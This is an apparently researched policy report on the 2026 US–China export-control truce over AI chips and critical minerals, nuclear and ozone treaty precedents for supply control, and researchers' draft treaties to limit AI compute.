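The suspensions began to run out in November 2026. In September the two governments had agreed to extend what lawyers call the Busan Agreement until 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). Both governments then issued new notices, and China separately extended the suspension of its December 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States.

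| Government | Suspended measure | First end date | New end date | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | Controls on the companies that BIS lists by name |
| China | Controls of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | Licensing of seven rare earths since April 2025 |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 | Licensing, and a ban on exports for American military use |

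The truce also covers trade measures unrelated to chips. The National reports that China continued to suspend a 24% tariff on American goods while charging 10%, and that the United States extended its suspension of measures against Chinese shipping. *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026) adds that China again suspended export controls on 16 American organisations.

When the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, China lost part of its reason for keeping the bargain, much as Malaysia did. But China stayed in, because the US could still restore the Affiliates Rule and China could still restore its mineral controls, so each still had something to lose.

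### How each side enforces it

Neither government has to prove a breach before it responds. BIS can reinstate the Affiliates Rule without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). If BIS does nothing, the rule returns automatically when the suspension expires. Unlike a treaty, which usually continues until a party leaves it, this truce ends unless both governments keep renewing it.

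The threat is strong because replacement suppliers would take years to develop. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers use, according to American government estimates cited in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The same report says Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in 2025. In repeated-game terms, cheating is unattractive because a formal breach would meet a quick and damaging response.

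Informal breaches are harder to detect because a government has to publish a rule to reimpose it, while a licensing office can just work slowly. American complaints have mostly been about this kind of failure to deliver. In early November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged China to implement its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer mentioned rare earths and farm purchases. A former senior American official told The National that some in the government believed China had "overpromised and underdelivered". The officials did not publish figures that would let outsiders check these complaints.

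China's complaints are about new American controls. In June its commerce ministry objected to an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry, according to *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The move was probably the BIS guidance of 31 May on chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

The rule on renting chips in foreign data centres caused a larger dispute. BIS released it days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the two leaders' "important consensus", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

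The new rule is hard to call a breach of the published terms, because the United States had promised to suspend the Affiliates Rule and kept it suspended. But like the Affiliates Rule, the new rule takes a company's parent into account, so a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary can lose access to rented AI chips even during the suspension. BIS can also blacklist subsidiaries one at a time. In late November it added the Singapore company Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to a trade blacklist, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. If the leaders privately agreed to avoid new controls, Washington broke that promise, but without a joint text outsiders can't tell whether they made such an agreement.

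On 24 November, a week after making its threat, the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban rather than carry out the threat immediately. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that reimposing the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A penalty that large may deter a complete collapse of the truce but seem excessive as a response to one new American rule. The short extension also lets Beijing wait until January and use the threat then. By then it will have to weigh the 20% tariff on Chinese goods that Washington proposed in late November.

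### Permission to sell, and chips delivered

Washington has also used permission to sell chips as a bargaining tool. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the US export-control thresholds of October 2023. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it anyway, but in July it promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal on Chinese magnets. Nvidia later agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

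Trump went much further in December 2025, when he allowed sales of the H200. It computes about as fast as the H100, or more than six times as fast as the H20, and has more memory. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

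Reports differ on who made this bargain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated, while The Vanguard USA relays an account in which Trump arranged it with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The second account fits Beijing's behaviour better, because Beijing restricted imports of the chips it had supposedly negotiated to get.

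Washington had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies by the end of May 2026, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong by mid-July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the companies had to keep most of their American allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

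Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At roughly $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, or 11% of the number approved by May. The Vanguard USA mentions a report that 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. At the same price they would be worth $15 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the report is wrong.

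Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason.

### Whether to trade controls for concessions

Lutnick favours selling chips to China, and Bessent has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump says he wants to sell only "older chips", and that China will make its own if it can't buy American ones. Supporters of a bargain can also cite 2025, when American concessions helped restore the supply of minerals that factories needed immediately.

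The H200 sales give this case limited support. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If so, selling the chips did not stop that effort, and the concession was worth less to Beijing than Washington may have thought. China protested more strongly about losing access to rented chips, which can be newer than any it is allowed to import.

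Critics worry that the chips will strengthen China's armed forces. A Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The article also reports a congressional committee's finding that Alibaba and ByteDance suggested, through Nvidia, changes to the planned licence conditions. It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of the changes.

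Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both those who would withhold chips and those who would trade them. The London think tank argues that better algorithms and smuggling have weakened hardware controls, so focusing on chips misses much of what determines AI progress. It concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Its point about allies seems stronger, because the Dutch and Japanese can't easily plan around an American policy that changes with each negotiation.

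Trading away export controls also weakens the legal case for them. A government that drops a restriction in return for minerals or farm purchases will find it harder to convince a WTO panel that the restriction was necessary for its essential security. The 25% tariff weakens the case further, since it would raise up to $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales. Washington could answer that giving up one security measure to obtain minerals for its weapons industry is a security decision. While the Appellate Body is not functioning, the security argument matters more for persuading allies than for winning a case.

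### The dialogue on AI

Trump and Xi agreed on a separate dialogue about AI risks when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the leaders agreed on the term. The Chinese version calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither announcement specifies which incidents a government must report or how soon.

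Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This agreement is broader than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the parts that The Straits Times reports do not mention guardrails.

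None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute or a duty to disclose it. Chips were an obvious source of tension in Shenzhen, but both governments publicly treat the dispute over them as a matter of trade and security. The two governments could discuss compute in the AI dialogue later, and the treaties that researchers have drafted would need them to. For now, Bessent presents the competition over chips as separate from what the two sides have agreed about AI.

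## Nuclear and ozone treaties as models of supply control

The United States and China haven't agreed to limit or disclose compute, but both belong to two treaty systems that restrict what states may make or sell. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids most states to build nuclear weapons and provides for inspections to verify compliance. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nuclear control also relies on non-binding guidelines, while nearly all of the ozone system's rules are legally binding.

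### How treaty and guidelines divide the work

The NPT has different rules for two groups of states. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which exploded a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their nuclear weapons but must not pass them on. All other parties promise not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV gives every party a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

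The treaty also controls supply. Under Article III, no party may export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks. The treaty doesn't list the equipment, but a group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, drew up a list in 1974. According to a collection of export control documents from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the committee chose to be informal and to make decisions that would not legally bind its members.

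In the same year, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters, including France, which had not joined the NPT, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The NSG now has 48 participating governments, including China and Russia, and describes itself as voluntary and not legally binding. It decides by consensus and has no formal secretariat, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

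Article III of the treaty requires safeguards on the exported material, while the stricter NSG guidelines call for safeguards on the buyer's whole nuclear programme. NSG participants also agree that if one government has refused a dual-use export, the others will consult it before approving that export, a rule that Wassenaar lacks.

The treaty therefore creates the duty, and the guidelines define it precisely enough for a licensing officer to apply. Governments can update the lists at a meeting. But amending the NPT, which the parties have never done, requires a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and the change binds only the states that ratify it.

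### From declaration to the Security Council

Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. The operators keep accounts of the material. Inspectors add what arrived to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they can measure.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. Its books should show 510 kg. If inspectors measure 507 kg, 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". Someone may have taken it, or the instruments may be slightly wrong. A 1% error in measuring the plutonium received would be 8 kg.

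The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% uranium-235, a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they differ from the critical mass a bomb needs.

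How often inspectors need to check nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into bomb components. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to discover a diversion while other states still have time to respond.

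During a visit, inspectors count items, take samples, check seals and review camera footage. The glossary also describes how a state might deceive them, for example by putting dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave. An operator of several data centres could move servers between them to deceive inspectors in the same way.

If the evidence points to a breach, the IAEA's director general reports to its board of 35 states, which can call on the government to comply and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can suspend technical help, but only the Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. The Council's five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states, and any of them can veto a resolution.

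### Iraq, North Korea, India and Iran

Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors visit the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret uranium enrichment programme at other sites. Earlier inspections had successfully accounted for declared material, but inspectors had rarely looked for material that a state hadn't declared.

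Governments repaired the system with both non-binding and binding agreements. According to the NSG's account, which doesn't name Iraq, much of the programme consisted of buying unlisted dual-use goods and building listed equipment from them. The NSG adopted non-binding guidelines on dual-use goods in 1992. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a binding addition to a state's safeguards agreement. Under it, the state reports on more activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. The guidelines came about five years earlier, but only a binding agreement could give inspectors a right of entry. The protocol binds only states that accept it, and Argentina and Brazil are among those that have not.

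North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992, nearly five years after the treaty's deadline. Inspectors soon found from samples that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, announced that it would leave the treaty, and then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States that was generally understood to be non-binding, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, until the deal collapsed in a dispute over secret uranium enrichment.

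In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT immediately. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea counted the days of notice that had passed in 1993. Governments never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, although one summary, *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), leaves North Korea out of its count of 188 parties. The Security Council imposed no nuclear sanctions until after North Korea's first test, in October 2006. Verification had succeeded within months of the first inspections, but no government was willing and able to impose a penalty large enough to stop the programme.

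India never joined the NPT, so the NSG's rule on whole-programme safeguards barred participants from selling it reactors or fuel. The United States wanted closer relations with India and asked the NSG for an exception, which all 45 participants at the time agreed to in September 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows nuclear exports for peaceful use in Indian civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. India's promises included aligning its export controls with the NSG's.

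The exemption probably didn't breach the NPT, because the exports remain under safeguards. The participants had waived only their own stricter rule, which took no amendment or ratification. Supporters could point out that India opened more of its reactors to inspection. The IAEA found no diversion of the safeguarded Indian material in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Critics objected that the NSG had rewarded a country for staying outside the treaty, and that imported fuel let India save its own uranium for weapons. The case shows that non-binding rules are flexible, but also that a powerful participant can use that flexibility to favor a friendly country.

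Iran's case illustrates how a detailed inventory loses much of its value when inspectors lose access. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the attacks began. That contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. As of November 2025, inspectors had still not verified where this uranium was, and a new round of American and Israeli strikes began three months later.

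### How the Montreal Protocol limits supply

The Montreal Protocol requires every party to phase out the listed chemicals, though it gives poorer countries more time. The NPT, by contrast, allows some states to keep nuclear weapons and prohibits the rest from having them.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits both production and consumption. It defines production as what a country makes, minus what it destroys and what its factories turn entirely into other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so a country that produces 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 counts as consuming 70. Governments can calculate consumption from factory and customs records without tracking where each canister is used.

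Richer countries first had to keep their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, at or below its 1986 level. They then had to cut it to 25% of that level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential. Poorer countries had until 2010 to reach zero.

Two provisions brought in states that might have stayed out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, unless the parties found that a non-party was already following the rules. A country outside the protocol would therefore lose both suppliers and customers. The parties also created a fund in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund met their main demand. Every UN member has since joined.

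The parties can also tighten the protocol's limits unusually fast, in about a year. A proposed change to the limits on a chemical already listed, called an adjustment, must reach the parties six months before their meeting. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided they include majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party, even those that voted against it.

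The parties have made adjustments at seven meetings, always by consensus. The original text required a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state has to ratify.

However, American courts might not enforce every later decision. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that exemptions the parties had agreed for the pesticide methyl bromide were not law it could enforce against the US government. Those exemptions weren't formal adjustments, so the ruling doesn't settle whether courts would enforce adjustments. But an American negotiator would expect the same challenge to a chip treaty if foreign governments could help change its thresholds.

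### How scientists found the forbidden CFC-11

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The phase-out should have ended its production worldwide in 2010, leaving only leaks from old foam and equipment. In May 2018, scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had been falling more slowly than expected since about 2013. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts the global rise in emissions at 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year.

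A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They combined frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of how winds carry the gas. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase made up at least 40–60% of the global rise and came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They concluded that someone had probably produced new CFC-11. They couldn't trace the rest of the rise because many parts of the world have too few measuring stations.

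The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found some of the buyers by surveying Chinese foam companies. More than 85% of those surveyed confirmed using CFC-11, according to the EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*. Chinese authorities inspected factories and reported arrests, seizures and demolished plants, but found only very small amounts of CFC-11 compared with what the air measurements implied, according to the University of Bristol.

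Emissions fell anyway, and in 2019 eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11, less than its average of 7,200 before the rise. That November the parties adopted the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3* to strengthen the protocol's enforcement, and they have since adopted several more decisions to close gaps in atmospheric monitoring. The quick response probably prevented a serious delay in the ozone layer's recovery, although much of the new gas is still in foam and will leak out over decades.

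The case supports the managerial school more than it supports its critics. Nobody imposed trade sanctions on China, and no published evidence shows that its government approved the production. More likely, local officials failed to control small factories that could save money by using a banned chemical. Public evidence embarrassed the Chinese government, which had accepted about $150 million from the protocol's fund to close its CFC plants and had little reason to protect the factories. A government that was secretly breaking a chip agreement for military advantage would have a strong reason to resist such pressure.

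Detection was also slow, with about five years passing between the start of the rise and its publication. In the earlier worked example, an agreement would survive a delay that long only if governments valued next year's benefits at least 87% as much as this year's.

### Chips compared with uranium and CFCs

| Property | Nuclear material | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countability | Measured by weight, with some error | Measured in tonnes, from national reports | Separate units that inspectors can count exactly |
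| Shelf life | Thousands of years or more | Years in storage, decades in foam | Several years, losing value as faster chips appear |
| Civilian value | Reactor fuel is valuable; weapons-grade material has few civilian uses | High in 1987, low once replacements existed | Very high and rising |
| Producers | About a dozen countries enrich uranium | A few large firms at first, but small plants can make them | One to three firms at many steps |
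| Substitutes | None for a bomb; many for electricity | Affordable replacements | Older chips, more efficient algorithms |
| Remote detectability | Tests and reactors are fairly easy to detect, enrichment plants are not | Air samples reveal emissions from hundreds of kilometres away | Large data centres are visible, but their computations are not |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but it is harder to determine how many are dangerous. The significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, has a physical basis, and that amount is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. An AI agreement might use 10²⁶ training operations as its equivalent, a threshold that some governments have used for extra scrutiny. About 8,000 H100s could perform that many operations in a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with half the compute, 4,000 chips would be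 enough, and inspectors would have to lower their figure.

Chips become outdated quickly, which should make a chip agreement easier to enforce. North Korea could keep its plutonium after leaving the NPT, whereas a country that left a chip agreement would hold a stock of chips that steadily fell behind newer ones. This doesn't apply to the machines that make chips, because the lithography machines that Chinese firms have stockpiled can also produce newer designs.

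Chips also differ from both precedents because the same chips can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons typically use about 90%, so a state can have nuclear electricity without material close to weapons grade. AI chips have no such dividing line, so inspectors who find the declared number will still not know what the chips are used for.

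### The case for and against the nuclear analogy

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a chip treaty and gives the best argument for borrowing from nuclear control. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, Belfield points out, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Suppliers could therefore offer chips to countries that accept inspections and deny them to others. Buyers would continue to depend on suppliers because they need each new generation of chips to stay competitive, whereas a country that has enough plutonium for a bomb needs its supplier much less.

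Belfield concedes that refusing chips to some countries would encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and rival chip industries. Countries without chips could also resent the arrangement, as many resent the NPT for letting only five states keep nuclear weapons. He answers that American export controls already have these drawbacks, and that a treaty would at least give excluded countries a way to gain access.

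The more serious difficulty is that the NPT has never capped the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA inspects only the facilities they offer. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and China is the main competitor. An agreement on the NPT's pattern could govern which other countries get advanced chips, but it would not restrict the United States and China, the two states most likely to build the most dangerous systems. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals through separate bilateral treaties.

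### The case for and against the ozone analogy

The Montreal Protocol is the better model if the aim is to limit every country, including the most powerful. Its formula would work for chips, since a government could calculate how many chips its country gained each year by adding imports to domestic production and subtracting exports. A ban on selling to non-parties might be more effective than it was for CFCs, because most countries could not build a chip industry to escape it. The adjustment procedure would also suit thresholds that become outdated within a year or two, and it shows that binding rules can change quickly.

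But the protocol had an advantage that a chip agreement would lack. Chemical companies could develop replacements and sell them to the same customers, so governments gave up little by banning CFCs. Keeping CFCs also didn't make any country stronger than its rivals. With compute, a government that secretly kept more than its rivals could gain a lasting economic or military lead, and the others could not buy a substitute for the compute they gave up.

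A complete ban is also easier to verify than a cap. Once nobody was allowed to make CFC-11, a rise in emissions was strong evidence of a violation. Carbon tetrachloride, another chemical under the protocol, is harder to police because factories are still allowed to use it to make other chemicals. According to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, a study based on about 12,000 air samples, the region still emitted around 7,600 tonnes of it a year, long after the 2010 phase-out of uses that release it into the air. That measurement alone can't show how much came from illegal use and how much from leaks in legal production. A limit on AI chips would almost certainly leave millions of legal ones in use, so inspectors would have the same trouble telling permitted from forbidden activity.

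## Proposed treaties on AI chips

So far, treaties to limit AI chips exist only as researchers' drafts. In July 2024, Baker observed that the people calling for binding rules on AI, among them Pope Francis, had not worked out how such rules would operate. Researchers published three proposals over the next sixteen months. The most detailed would limit every country, including the United States and China, so it resembles the Montreal Protocol more than the NPT.

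Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect companies to build it before anyone knows how to make it safe, and want to postpone it, possibly for decades.

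The draft would almost certainly bind states that adopted it as written, even though it is called an agreement, because it has parties, a date of entry into force and a withdrawal clause. A very similar version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the same danger, uses the word "treaty".

### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of operations (FLOP) used in training, the process that sets a model's parameters. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep using models they already had, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

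The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have immediate effects, because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times that amount. The limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which some governments have applied extra scrutiny. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and if the limit were too high, there might be no chance to correct it after it failed. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

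### Registering and moving chips

Each government would have to find every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, register it with a new Coalition Technical Body, and move it to a monitored site. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if a fast enough connection joined them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. An owner running 16 unregistered H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed could reach the monitored range, which starts at 10²² operations, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the banned range, which starts at 10²⁴.

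Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters would move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

The draft gives governments 120 days to do all this, which looks unrealistic given the timetable in its appendix. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the rest would take about two years. A government acting in good faith could therefore be in breach for most of that time because registration is slow, the kind of reason the managerial school emphasises. Staged deadlines would solve this, but would also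 give a dishonest government longer to hide its chips.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a registered site, and production would stop wherever they could not do this. The United States and China could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile them for a sudden attempt to build superintelligence.

### Why chipmaking machines face stricter rules

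Members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would have no such presumption, and both the United States and China would have to agree to each one.

Chips are useful for only a few years, but the machines that make them can keep producing for much longer. If Anyone Builds It describes the drafters' biggest worry, that a country will join the treaty, build a chip industry with imported machines, and then leave.

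The rule would cover sales within a country as well as between countries, so China could stop an American toolmaker from supplying a factory in Arizona. Taiwan could not easily join as a state. Sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial, which would cut TSMC off from new machines. Scher and colleagues suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan, like the one under which it already accepts IAEA inspections.

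Members would need authorisation to sell countries outside the agreement any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better, including many used in cars and household electronics. This would put more pressure on non-members than the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in CFCs. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could prohibit that too.

### Two proposals with other aims

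Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let companies keep training frontier models under supervision. National regulators would assess training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and an International AI Agency would write common safeguards, check that countries followed them, and help members benefit from AI. Countries that make advanced chips would sell them in bulk only to states the agency had found compliant.

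Belfield proposes a gradual approach, starting with a register of advanced chips. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin the register. Audits would follow, and then hardware features, such as one that stops a chip from working unless it keeps receiving permission. Suppliers would refuse chips to countries that stayed outside the safeguards only at the last stage.

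In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above agreed safety thresholds anywhere in the world. It would combine technical limits on hardware, systems for tracing it, and regulators with the power to act. They borrow from financial regulation and emergency mobilisation as well as arms control. They aim to establish what a pause would require, and don't claim to have resolved everything it depends on. Scher and colleagues list the paper among earlier plans for preventing superintelligence.

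The MIRI draft and Belfield's proposal differ on nearly every important term.

| | Agreement to prevent superintelligence | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring from 10²² | Risk assessment above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Likely change in thresholds | Down, as algorithms improve | Up, to cover only the largest models |
| First members | The United States and China | The United States and allies that supply chips |
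| Reason to join | Access to chips and machines, and protection from sanctions or force | Access to advanced chips |
| Who decides on breaches | An Executive Council of the United States and China, by consensus | The agency judges compliance, and suppliers withhold chips |

Belfield's agreement has less need to be legally binding than the other proposal. Supplier countries can refuse to sell chips by adopting matching national controls, as they already do with chipmaking machines. They would need firmer legal arrangements mainly for the agency's inspections.

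### The argument for a treaty

The case for a binding chip treaty rests on four premises:

1. Advanced AI could do extreme harm, up to human extinction.
2. A single state or company could cause that harm, even if all the others held back.
3. Rivals will not hold back because of promises they can't verify.
4. Only a treaty can give inspectors the access they need to verify those promises.

Researchers disagree about how likely extreme harm is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and a survey of opinions can't establish who is right. One counterargument is that governments guard against much smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power, so even a 1% chance would justify strong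 precautions. Belfield would settle the question by testing each new generation of models. Scher and colleagues object that a test might reveal the danger only after the dangerous model exists.

Whether a single defector could undermine a treaty depends on how expensive the most capable models are. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. But Belfield expects the largest training runs to need computing clusters worth hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which very few states or companies could afford. If so, an agreement between those few might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that better algorithms keep lowering the cost of a given capability. The argument for including the United States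 and China is therefore strong, but how strong it is for including everyone else depends on how fast costs fall.

A sceptic could also doubt that verification is needed, since a government that really believed superintelligence would kill its own citizens would have no reason to build it, whatever its rivals did. But governments may disagree about the danger, or each may suspect the other of secretly thinking it can control the technology. Verification would help most in those cases, although a government that doubts the danger is also the least likely to let inspectors in.

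Inspectors can gain access without a treaty. Under the non-binding nuclear deal of 2015, Iran gave inspectors more access than its binding safeguards agreement required. A supplier could also make inspections a condition of selling chips. But Iran withdrew much of the extra access in 2021, after the United States had left the deal. Under a treaty, that would have been a breach, which might have discouraged Iran from doing it. A treaty would not have guaranteed access, since Iran later suspended cooperation that it was legally bound to provide.

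Inspectors arguably need a right of access that lasts even if relations between countries worsen, and domestic law that lets them into private buildings. Congress passed such a law in 1998 to admit chemical weapons inspectors to American plants. It could pass a similar law for data centres without a treaty, but it would be very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors unless China had promised to admit American ones.

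### Approval in Washington

Thirty-four senators could block the treaty. A president could instead seek approval by a simple majority in both houses of Congress, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 for a five-year interim agreement on missiles. But senators would probably resist using the same route for a permanent ban on a major industry's main activity.

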